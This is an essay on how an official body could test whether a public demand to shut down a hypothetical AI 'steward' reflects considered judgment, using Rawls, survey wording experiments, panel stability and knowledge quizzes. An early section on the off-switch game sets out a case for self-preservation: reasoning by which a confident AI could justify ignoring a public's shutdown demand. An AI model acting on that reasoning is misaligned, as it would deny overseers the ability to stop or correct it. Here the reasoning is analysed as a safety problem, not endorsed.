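# Measuring whether a collective decision about AI reflects considered judgment

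## What a considered judgment is, and why an override rule would ask for one

A considered judgment is one that people reach with the relevant information, after weighing reasons, and without distortion by fear, haste or manipulation. The philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its standard form in the 1950s, to identify the moral judgments that an ethical theory ought to fit. Survey researchers have a related concern, that people answer many poll questions with little thought or information. Both concerns apply to decisions about advanced AI. If a public demands that a powerful system be stopped, should it matter whether people have thought about it, and could anyone tell?

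Suppose a country has handed its electricity grid and its hospitals to an AI steward, an advanced AI that makes far-reaching decisions on a society's behalf. No country has gone this far, though the Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold used the allocation of health-service resources as their example of a moral question that AI already raises. One night in January the steward cuts power to a district to save the rest of the grid, a hospital's backup generators fail, and thirty patients die. Within a week 70% of the public want the steward shut down. Under the country's override rule, the steward must obey an override demand (a collective demand to stop, replace or overrule it) if the demand expresses considered judgment. An official body looks for indicators, measurable signs that an opinion is considered, and decides whether to certify the demand, which would oblige the steward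 to obey.

The body might certify a panic as considered judgment. This false acceptance could do serious harm, because shutting down an AI that sits inside power grids, communications and finance may be impossible without disrupting a civilization, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, warns. The body might also refuse a real change of mind, a false rejection that leaves people living under a steward they have examined carefully and no longer want. Either error could still lead to a good outcome, since people can be right about the steward while panicking or wrong after careful thought. The rule tests only how they came to their demand, not whether the demand is wise.

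### Why the quality of the decision matters to the machine

A small piece of game theory shows why anyone would want such a filter. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot whose only goal is to serve a human's interests, but which is unsure what those interests are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide. Let U be the plan's worth to the human, with zero for being off, and let π(U) be the probability that the human lets a plan of that worth go ahead. The robot's incentive to leave the switch in human hands is

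$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

which is the expected worth of deferring minus the expected worth of the best thing the robot could do without asking. If the human stops all the bad plans and none of the good ones, Δ is never negative, since the human's choice carries information that the robot lacks.

Human error makes deferring less valuable. Suppose a steward sees an 80% chance that its continued operation is worth +10 to the public and a 20% chance that it is worth −20 (invented numbers). Carrying on regardless has an expected worth of 4, while deferring to an infallible public has an expected worth of 8. If the public also shuts down a beneficial steward half the time, deferring is worth only 4, no better than carrying on. If the steward is instead 99% confident that its operation is beneficial, it has reason to defer only if the public wrongly shuts it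 down less than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate human fallibility with a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have a big red off switch. A steward that was confident enough would have the same reason to ignore an electorate, even though voters are more competent than a toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning for a robot that is too certain of what people want and knows they are irrational.

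An override rule fixes in advance which demands bind the steward, so the steward does not make this calculation itself. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a blunter solution, an AI that accepts legitimate human decisions about its own operation, shutdown included, and accepts by default when legitimacy is unclear. The paper's reasoning is that an AI's belief that its own shutdown would harm humanity is the belief most exposed to self-serving bias. Such a default would make false rejections rare but increase false acceptances.

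### Ulysses and his crew

The usual case for resisting a present demand rests on the Ulysses contract, in which people bind themselves now against what they expect to want later. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas for release. A public that installs a steward and instructs it not to give in to panics is making a similar bargain. (*Humanity Needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the image the other way and would have people bind themselves against the lure of AI.) In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one pleading for release. In the poem, Circe has described the danger beforehand. The steward has no such warning, and a public demanding release may be panicking or may have noticed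 a real danger.

Lucidity doesn't settle whether a judgment is considered, either. In a Tanner Lecture, the economist Thomas Schelling discussed Captain Ahab pleading with his men not to cauterize his wound. They did it anyway, even though Ahab understood the stakes until the iron touched him, probably better than Schelling or the audience did.

Psychiatry has a real form of Ulysses contract, the self-binding directive. A person with bipolar disorder, for example, consents in advance to compulsory treatment in a future crisis and, as *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, cannot revoke that consent in the circumstances for which it was written. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people with the diagnosis. They found that 82% favoured such directives,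 most of them because illness distorts their thinking. But among the 65 who rejected the idea, 40% held that their thinking when unwell could be valid. Gergel and colleagues say the main concern in the field is how to be certain that a person's capacity to decide is impaired when doctors apply the directive. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, and van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients, 13 professionals and one policy expert there. The risks raised in those interviews included difficulty in deciding when to activate a directive.

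People also change their minds. *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* notes that clinicians have to ask whether a patient has changed their mind since signing an advance directive, and suggests that directives not reviewed for a set period could lose their binding force. A steward's mandate could also lapse if it were not reviewed for a set period.

The analogy with a whole society has two weaknesses. First, a Ulysses contract normally requires an expected period of bad judgment. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects such contracts for patients who receive animal organs because those patients expect no such period. The certifying body has to find out whether a public is in one after an accident. Second, the people bound may not be those who agreed to the binding. Elster had earlier treated constitutions as self-binding, but in *Ulysses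 Unbound* (2000), a book that shares its title with Pelc's essay, he came to think it nearer the truth that in politics people bind others. He points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears. Some of the 70% will have voted against the steward or been children when it arrived.

### Rawls's conditions

In a 1951 paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls set out seven conditions for a considered judgment. Some closely resemble indicators that survey researchers use. The public in the example would struggle to meet most of the seven.

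| Rawls's condition (1951) | Survey counterpart | The 70%, one week after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is immune from the foreseeable consequences of the judgment | None | Fail: they all depend on the grid |
| The judge does not stand to gain in an immediate and personal way | None | Some do, such as engineers who would get their jobs back |
| The conflict of interests is real, and preferably ordinary and not too hard | None | Real, but neither ordinary nor easy |
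| Careful inquiry into the facts comes first, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side | Informedness; balanced briefing in a deliberative poll | Unlikely so soon |
| The judge feels certain | Questions about how sure respondents are | Probably pass |
| Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases alike | Stability over time | No similar cases to compare |
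| The judgment does not come from consciously applying an ethical principle | None | Anyone who objects on principle to rule by machines fails |

The last row makes sense given Rawls's purpose. His paper uses considered judgments to test moral principles, and the test would be circular if people had derived their judgments from those principles. Rawls didn't design the list to decide whose demands a government must obey. Used that way, it would disqualify nearly everyone with a stake in the answer, so an override rule can use only parts of it.

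Two other parts of the paper transfer better. Before defining considered judgments, Rawls describes a competent judge, who needs only normal intelligence but looks for reasons on both sides and will reconsider given new evidence. The idea of reason-responsiveness, which the seven conditions leave out, comes from this description. Rawls also insists that competence must not depend on what the judge concludes. This matters a great deal for an override rule, because if officials treat a wish to shut down the steward as a symptom of panic, no demand for a shutdown can ever pass.

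Two decades later, Rawls gave a shorter list. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition), he excludes judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when "upset or frightened", or when they stand to gain. The remaining judgments are made by someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly, in conditions where the common excuses for a mistake do not apply. Rawls adds that similar criteria identify considered judgments of any kind, which gives some reason to apply them to politics. Even these judgments may contain distortions, and people may revise them after comparing them with general principles. Rawls calls the end state of that process reflective equilibrium.

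Fear is the difficult item because thirty deaths both frighten people and give them evidence. If a woman is scared because she has just learned that her father's ventilator depends on the steward, her fear comes from a true and relevant fact, and discarding her judgment because she is scared would discard that fact too. Only fear that distorts judgment should count against a demand, and asking people how frightened they feel won't show whether it does.

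### Three meanings of "considered"

So far the word "considered" has covered at least three things. It can describe how a person reached an opinion, by gathering facts and weighing reasons before deciding. It can describe properties the opinion has now, such as being stable, informed and tied to reasons. Or it can describe a hypothetical opinion that people would hold under better conditions.

An opinion can easily satisfy one of these readings and fail another. A man who took his hostility to the steward from his brother years ago, and has since learned many facts about it, may hold an opinion with excellent properties but a poor history. His neighbour has given the matter no thought but would want the shutdown just as firmly after a month's study, so her demand passes only on the hypothetical reading.

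Survey researchers discuss considered judgment in terms of opinion "quality", the subject of *Opinion quality in public opinion research* (Price and Neijens, 1997). A follow-up, *Deliberative Polls* (Price and Neijens, 1998), examined techniques meant to capture opinion that is "better informed or more deliberative" than what ordinary polls record. Being informed differs from having deliberated, since a person can know a great deal about an issue without ever having weighed it. *An instrument for collecting informed opinions* (Neijens, de Ridder and Saris, 1992) described an earlier method that aimed at both, the Choice Questionnaire, which presents respondents with the options and their consequences and helps them work through the material before choosing. Quality in this sense does not depend on giving the right answer.

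The deliberative poll uses the hypothetical meaning of considered judgment. It surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced briefings, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. In *Considered Opinions*, their account of the first such poll (Manchester, 1994), Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell say that the method aims to show what the public would think if it thought harder and knew more. Proposals about AI have also tended towards this meaning. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) describes an "AI Nanny", an early sketch of something like a steward. It would be strongly inhibited from taking actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them in advance. It would also keep an open mind when "intelligent, thoughtful humans" suggest that it has misread its goals, though Goertzel doesn't say who would decide which humans are thoughtful.

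Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, went furthest, proposing that a superintelligent AI act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky also saw the danger in this reasoning, and would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's will while Fred protested. People who demand an override are also protesting, so a steward that answers them with a forecast of what they would think on reflection is in the same position as that politician, even if the forecast is good.

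### From one person to a public

Rawls's account concerns a single judge. A public's judgment is harder to assess, because a group can hold a position that makes no sense when its members' reasons are added together. Suppose people agree that the steward should be shut down if it was at fault in the accident or if human engineers would run the grid more safely. Three groups of equal size might answer as follows.

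| | At fault? | Humans safer? | Shut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Group 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each group is consistent, yet two-thirds of the public demand a shutdown while two-thirds reject each ground for it. Philosophers call this kind of result the discursive dilemma, and testing individuals one at a time would not reveal it.

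Errors in a large group cancel out only if they go in opposite directions. A panic pushes people the same way, and so does a false report that all of them have read, even if each person weighed it carefully. This is a problem for the view, which Luskin and colleagues describe and dispute, that badly informed people's errors cancel out and leave the overall split much as it would be if everyone were well informed.

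It is also not obvious whose opinions to count. Suppose that of every 100 people, 70 want the shutdown and 30 don't, but only 20 of the 70 have thought it through, compared with 25 of the 30. Most of the people who have thought it through then don't want the shutdown. Yudkowsky would also count the strength of preferences, so that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might yield to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Any override rule has to choose among these ways of counting before anyone measures opinions, and that choice can determine the outcome.

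### The indicators

The signs that a certifying body could look for are these:

- Stability under rewording is how far answers stay the same when the pollster changes the wording of a question but not its substance.
- Stability over time is how far the same people give the same answer weeks or months later.
- Informedness is how far people know the facts, options and consequences that bear on their choice.
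- Reason-responsiveness is how far opinions rest on reasons and change when the reasons change.
- The opinion shift in a deliberative poll is the difference between what a random sample thinks before and after learning about an issue and discussing it.

Each of these is evidence of considered judgment, but none is the same as considered judgment. A lifelong prejudice is stable, and a well-informed engineer can panic. A citizen who has thought hard about the steward may still give different answers in February and June because the accident inquiry published its report in April.

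## Does the answer survive rewording and time?

The certifying body's easiest checks on the 70% who want the steward shut down are to ask the question in different words and to ask it again later. If the majority disappears when a pollster changes a verb or a month passes, it is hard to say what judgment the steward would be obeying. Survey researchers have used both checks for decades and still disagree about what it means when people's answers change.

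### Giving two halves of a sample different questions

Pollsters test wording with a split-ballot experiment. They divide a sample at random, give each half a different version of the question and compare the answers. Because the split is random, a difference larger than sampling error must come from the wording.

Donald Rugg published an early example of a wording effect in 1941. When interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, 46% said yes. When they asked a matching sample whether it should allow such speeches, 62% said no. Forbidding a speech and not allowing it have the same effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher. For the same reason, a body that asks whether to shut the steward down may find a smaller majority than one that asks whether to let it continue.

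The size of a framing effect is a subtraction. If p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the shares who choose an option under each wording, and n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of people in each half, then

$$d = p_A - p_B \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the most famous case in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told participants that a disease would probably kill 600 people and offered two programmes. They told one group of 152 that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. They offered another group of 155 the same programmes but described them by deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under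 the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

So d is 50 percentage points, give or take 10. On that estimate, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. The true share could be higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Nobody can tell which participants would have switched, because each saw only one wording. An override rule could therefore use a split ballot to show that a majority depends on the wording of the question, but not to separate citizens who have thought about the steward from those who haven't.

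### When two wordings are the same question

The disease problem uses what researchers call an equivalency frame, which describes identical outcomes in two ways. Most political framing instead uses emphasis frames, which draw attention to one consideration over another. For example, one pollster might open with the thirty dead patients and another with the millions whose lights stayed on. Both statements are true, and a person who leans towards shutdown after the first and away from it after the second may be weighing two things that really conflict. A flip under an equivalency frame therefore looks like much stronger evidence that a demand doesn't reflect considered judgment than a flip under an emphasis frame.

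But equivalent wordings can convey different information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed in 2003 that people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about the cup's past. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain programme better than one that saves exactly 200. When Mandel wrote "exactly 200", the framing effect disappeared. If a minister says that the steward "failed" 3% of hospitals rather than that it "protected" 97%, voters may reasonably infer that the minister thinks 3% is a lot.

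In the disease problem, people read one description, or frame, and answer alone. The political scientist James Druckman varied these conditions in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), an experiment with nearly 600 people that used the disease problem and others like it. Some participants saw a single frame and answered alone. Others also saw the opposing frame. The rest discussed the problem in small groups before answering. In some groups everyone had read the same frame, and in others the members had read different ones.

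Reading a single frame alone produced the usual large effects. Seeing the opposing frame, or talking to people who had seen it, greatly reduced these effects and often removed them. Discussion among people who had all read the same frame reduced them less.

A country arguing about a steward is closer to the mixed groups if people hear from someone who disagrees with them. A framing effect in the first week may therefore reflect how little of the argument has reached people more than their capacity to judge. But a citizen whose friends and news sources all describe the blackout in the same way is like someone in Druckman's like-minded groups, however much they discuss it. The body can partly correct for this by including both descriptions in the question, but it would then be measuring an opinion that people held for the length of one interview.

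### Wording experiments on AI

Answers to questions about AI have sometimes depended less on wording than the disease problem would suggest. In an early American survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked random groups how carefully society should manage "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". According to *Appendix C* of the survey's report, the choice of term made no difference. In April 2023 the pollster YouGov split a sample into three groups and asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% in the group given only the question, 61% in the group also given a case for the pause, and 60% in the group given arguments on both sides.

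Rethink Priorities, a research group, then ran its own survey on a pause with somewhat more neutral wording and estimated support at 51%, so a majority supported a pause in every version. The group still worried that people might give "pseudo-opinions" on such a complicated and unfamiliar subject. Similar totals across surveys can't rule this out, because people with no opinion may all respond the same way to a word such as "pause".

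More recent experiments have found that messages can change opinion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, describing AI's environmental effects as good to some participants and as bad to others. The positive message made people more optimistic about those effects, lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its adoption. This is emphasis framing, and it is also ordinary persuasion, because someone who learns that AI might cut emissions has a reason to support regulating it less.

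The biggest swing in recent polling occurred when a survey changed the alternatives on offer. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels to choose between pairs of policies in June 2026. One of the policies was a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe.

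| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wordings, which describe the ban in almost the same terms both times, and the same people apparently answered all three questions. If so, at least 42% of them chose the ban in the first row but not in the second. Anyone who likes standards best, then a ban, then no regulation would give exactly these answers. That ranking is consistent, though a certifying body might mistake the answers for confusion. The AI Policy Institute reads the 63% more as a rejection of having no regulation than as a call for prohibition.

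The same survey found the same pattern for local data centres. 57% of respondents would ban one if the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% would if the alternative came with safety and security requirements. A fair rewording test has to hold the alternatives fixed. Otherwise, anyone who wants a demand to fail can offer the public a more attractive alternative and then report that support for the demand has collapsed.

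The think tank also reports that support for federal oversight persists across eight framings, ranging from 59% to 78%. But the questions differ in policy as well as wording, from national-security testing to government-led standards, and respondents weren't randomly assigned to them. The results show that many kinds of oversight are popular, but not how much the wording of each question affected support.

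Leaving out a middle option can change a poll's results as much as loaded wording can. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans whether they would support the federal government blocking states from regulating AI, 31% said yes, 40% said no and 30% weren't sure. The think tank's survey offered a compromise, letting states regulate until Congress acts. Half of its respondents chose that, 16% would bar the states outright, and 14% were unsure. The two polls sampled different groups at different times, so the difference can't all be attributed to wording. Still, some of YouGov's uncertain 30% may have had an opinion that they couldn't express with the options offered.

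### Saying yes to everything

The survey question closest to an override rule was whether there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. In the think tank's poll, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% weren't sure. But some respondents agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, which is a common weakness of agree-or-disagree questions. The question also didn't mention any downside to having a switch, and a certifying body couldn't tell from the answers when people would want to use it.

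Researchers guard against automatic agreement by including a reversed statement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI with three statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first supported public campaigns to slow AI, the second supported government regulation that slows it, and the third opposed such regulation. The study flipped the third score, so that a 7 became a 1, and averaged the three.

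This helps only to a degree. Someone who strongly agrees with all three statements scores 7, 7 and 1, which averages 5. That person has contradicted themselves but is counted as a mild supporter of slowing AI down. For an override rule, the contradiction matters more than the average, so the body should count how many people endorse both a statement and its opposite before it averages any scores. A split ballot can't provide that count because each person sees only one wording.

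### One majority, several demands

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. As Transformer reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% thought it should come only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Together, 64% oppose building it now, but only the 34% would drop their objection if that confirmation came.

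Other polls have worded the question differently. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% in favour of a pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", with 16% opposed. The question told people that "some experts" had proposed the idea and gave no argument against it. In a Politico poll of September 2026, summarised in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce its risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported a survey taken the same week, found that very few people wanted AI stopped completely and that the public would rather slow it down. A few weeks later, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

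A campaigner could use real figures from these polls to argue that two-thirds of Americans want to halt AI, and a company could use them to argue that hardly anyone does. The polls asked different samples different questions at different times, so they can't isolate the effect of a word as a split ballot can. But they do show that a single majority can include people with many different demands.

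Suppose the certifying body breaks down the 70% who want the steward stopped. It asks the public to pick one of four outcomes and gets these (invented) results:

- 30% would let the steward carry on.
- 28% would shut it down for good.
- 24% would suspend it until the accident inquiry reports.
- 18% would replace it with human engineers.

Letting the steward carry on is now the most popular answer, although 70% reject it. If the body had asked only whether to shut the steward down for good, it might have found 28% support and rejected the demand. Suspension, which only 24% put first, may be the option that most people could accept. It beats carrying on by 70 to 30 if everyone who wants a shutdown or a replacement prefers suspension to letting the steward carry on. It could also beat permanent shutdown by 72 to 28, if those who want the steward replaced or allowed to carry on would choose suspension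 as the milder course.

"Replace" may cover more than one preference, since some of the 18% might accept another AI if the engineers turned out to be unavailable. A conjoint experiment could test this by showing people packages of features in random combinations and estimating how much each feature adds to a package's appeal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries to study which features of AI rules people prefer. For the steward, a package could specify who would run the grid, for how long, and what would have to happen before the steward returned. The body could then certify the view that the 70% share, that the steward must not carry on as it is, and hold a separate vote on what comes next. If it certified that shared view and then enforced a permanent shutdown, it would be imposing an option that 72% of people hadn't put first.

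### Asking the same people again

Repeating a poll with a fresh sample shows whether the overall result has changed. To find out whether individuals have changed their answers, a pollster has to question the same people again, in a survey called a panel.

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse analyzed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. The totals barely changed because about as many people switched in one direction as in the other. Converse concluded that many respondents had "non-attitudes", meaning they had no real opinion and answered only because an interviewer asked. This account best fitted a question about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business.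 On that question, he described a small group with fixed opinions and a large group answering more or less at random.

Christopher Achen reanalysed the same panel in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and attributed the changes in people's answers to the questions. A person with a settled view may answer a vague question differently on different days. Once Achen corrected for this error, the underlying opinions looked far steadier than the answers. He also found that the errors had little to do with how educated or politically interested people were, which is evidence against the idea that they came from uninformed people.

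With three waves it's possible to separate poor measurement from real change, using a method that the sociologist David Heise set out in 1969. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between people's answers in waves 1 and 2, and so on. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answer gives no clue to the second. Let ρ be the question's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion, and let s₁₂ be the correlation between people's true opinions in waves 1 and 2. If ρ is the same each time, errors in one wave have nothing to do with errors in another, and opinion in wave 3 depends on wave 1 only through wave 2, then

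$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}$$

Measurement error lowers every correlation by the same factor, whether the waves are a month apart or four years apart. Real change accumulates, so it lowers r₁₃ more than the other two. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives the reliability, and dividing r₁₃ by the reliability gives the true stability from wave 1 to wave 3:

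$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{13} = \frac{r_{13}^2}{r_{12}\, r_{23}}$$

Suppose a panel on the steward gives r₁₂ = r₂₃ = 0.6 and r₁₃ = 0.5. The reliability is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72, and the stability is 0.25/0.36, or about 0.69. The raw correlation of 0.5 therefore understates how settled opinion is. If r₁₃ were also 0.6, reliability would fall to 0.6 and stability would rise to 1, because answers that are as similar after two intervals as after one show no sign of accumulating change.

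### The same numbers, two publics

The correction doesn't settle the argument between Converse and Achen, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a yes-or-no question divides the public evenly, and 13 people in 20 give the same answer in any two waves, as in Converse's panel. Every correlation is then 0.3, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.3 and a stability of 1.

These figures fit Converse's public, in which 30% of people have a fixed opinion and the other 70% toss a coin every time. The 30% plus half of the 70% give matching answers, which makes 65%. The figures also fit Achen's public, in which everybody has a fixed opinion but the question is so bad that each answer has a 23% chance of coming out on the wrong side. This also makes 65% match. In both publics, 47.5% of people give the same answer in all three waves, and no analysis of these three answers can distinguish one public from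 the other.

The difference matters a great deal for an override rule. If everyone has a view of the steward, as in Achen's account, the pollster needs a better question. But if most people have no view, as in Converse's, their random answers can create a majority. For example, if the 30% with real opinions all wanted a shutdown and the other 70% answered by coin toss, 65% would say yes.

A longer questionnaire would distinguish Achen's account from Converse's. If the pollster asks ten differently worded questions about the steward in one sitting, all about as bad as the original, each of Achen's citizens will answer in line with their own view about eight times out of ten, while seventy per cent of Converse's will split their answers roughly evenly. A body that uses stability over time as an indicator should therefore ask several questions in each wave, and check whether each person's answers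 are consistent within a wave as well as stable across waves.

### What the Annenberg panel found

A panel survey now tracks opinion about AI, though it has only two waves so far. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on surveys of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Of the first sample, 1,241 people (93%) answered both times.

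| Question | February–March | June–July | Correlation between a person's two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% | 39% | 0.64 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | Not reported |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | 0.55 |

The first row looks like a public that has made up its mind. The drop from 42% to 39% is within sampling error. But a correlation of 0.64 leaves room for a good deal of movement underneath. If 15 people in every 100 stopped expecting a negative effect and 12 others started to, the total would fall by exactly those three points while 27 people changed their answer. (That split is invented, but it's roughly what a correlation of 0.64 would lead one to expect.)

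Nobody can tell from two waves how much of the movement was real, since 0.64 is reliability multiplied by stability and there is only one equation for the two unknowns. If the question has a reliability of 0.72, as in the example above, the underlying opinions correlate at 0.89 across the four months, which is very steady. If its reliability is 0.64, people's relative positions didn't change at all. The question doesn't seem unusually poor, judging by another figure in the same report. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how often they had used AI in the past month, their two answers correlated at 0.66, barely higher than their forecasts for the country. Some of them will have changed their habits between the waves, but a certifying body shouldn't expect opinions about a steward to be much more consistent than people's reports of their own behaviour.

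The last row of the table is the most instructive for an override rule. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. It rose by 12.5 points (plus or minus about 3.5) among people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part can't explain the increase. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that this was the largest shift on any AI question in the surveys, and that it came as protesters rallied in dozens of states and both New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres.

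Opposition to data centres may have grown because people got caught up in the protests, or because the protests taught them something important. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, points out in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* that opposition is widespread both in places with organised campaigns and in places without them. Heavy users of AI are also about as opposed as people who never use it (60% and 64%), although heavy users are much less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. So the shift doesn't seem to be due to local organisers alone, or to simply reflect a general dislike of AI. This is some evidence that people are judging data centres in particular, but it falls well short of showing that they weighed the matter. The think tank's survey that same June also suggests that many opponents would accept a data centre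 with the right rules.

A rule requiring opinion to hold steady for four months would have disqualified this majority in July, because opinion had changed since March. The same opposition, unchanged, could meet the same requirement the following winter, even if nobody's thinking had improved in between.

### How a panic could pass and a good reason fail

Correlations measure whether people keep their places relative to one another, so they don't detect a shift that everyone shares, which could happen in an emergency. If the blackout pushed every citizen two points towards shutdown on a ten-point scale (leaving aside those already near the top), the correlation between their answers before and after would be 1, suggesting perfect stability even though everyone had moved. The body also has to track the level of support, as Annenberg did with its data centre question.

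The method assumes that opinion drifts and doesn't bounce back, but it may bounce back after a panic that affects only some people. Suppose the body questions a panel in December, in the last week of January and again in May, and by May those who panicked have returned to their December opinions. The December and May answers will resemble each other at least as much as either resembles January's, so all three correlations might be 0.5. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.5 and a stability of 1, and treats the panic as noise from a badly written question. If people return more completely, so that the correlation between December and May (r₁₃) is 0.6 and the other two are 0.4, the stability is 2.25, which is impossible for a correlation.

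This panic would have been visible in the raw totals, since support for a shutdown would have jumped in January and fallen by May. But the body would have needed a panel in place before the accident, and it would have had to wait for the later results. Researchers check whether opinion shifts in deliberative polls last by surveying participants again months later, and some laws require a similar delay through waiting periods or repeated votes. In the steward's case, the delay leaves the accused system in charge of the hospitals until the third survey.

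Stability over time is also weak evidence of considered judgment. In Converse's panel, school desegregation was one of the policy questions on which people's answers changed least. A stability test would have passed both people who had thought hard about the issue and people who had held the same prejudice since childhood.

The woman who learned that her father's ventilator depends on the steward would fail the same test, because she was content with the steward in December and wanted it shut down in January. A third interview in May would show whether she still wanted the shutdown. The body would have to ask her what she knew to find out whether she had a good reason in January.

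## Do people know what they are deciding?

The simplest way to find out what a person knows is to give them a quiz. Political scientists have quizzed voters for decades, usually with a few questions about politics in general. They award a point for each right answer, and the total is the voter's knowledge score.

*Political Knowledge*, by the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij, shows how researchers choose quiz questions. In March 2019 the British Election Study put six true-or-false statements to 30,842 people. Ahlstrom-Vij kept the four that worked best together. People who got one of these right tended to get the others right too, which suggests that the four measure a single trait. Someone who guesses all four answers has a one-in-16 chance of full marks, but five-question quizzes tend to perform about as well as much longer ones.

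The political scientist Arthur Lupia objects that these questions reflect what academics and journalists think voters should know, and asks why a voter should need to know the chief justice's name. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that knowing the answers is like a medical symptom. A rash is a sign of measles, though it isn't the disease itself. Likewise, nobody needs the chief justice's name to vote well, but people who follow politics tend to know it.

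This reply assumes that people who know a lot about politics also know a lot about the issue in hand. Martin Gilens found in 2001 that knowing specific facts affects people's opinions separately from general political knowledge. Telling Americans that crime had fallen, or how little of the federal budget went on foreign aid, changed their opinions, and the effect was larger among people who already knew a lot about politics. A quiz therefore has to test specific facts about the steward. The reply also assumes that nobody has a reason to fake being informed. If a good score gives the public the power to shut the steward down, campaigners will circulate the answers, and the score may show only that people have read them.

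An ordinary quiz also scores a blank and a wrong answer the same. Someone who doesn't know how many patients died gets no points, and neither does someone who is wrongly sure that 3,000 did. The false belief is more worrying, because it could be the whole reason for that person's demand. The body could detect it by asking people how sure they are of each answer.

In the British data, people with full marks were disproportionately older, richer and more educated, so counting only people who score well would underrepresent other groups. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, repeats the political scientist Scott Althaus's warning that removing uninformed people from a poll also removes the needs and values of the groups they come from.

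### Simulating an informed public

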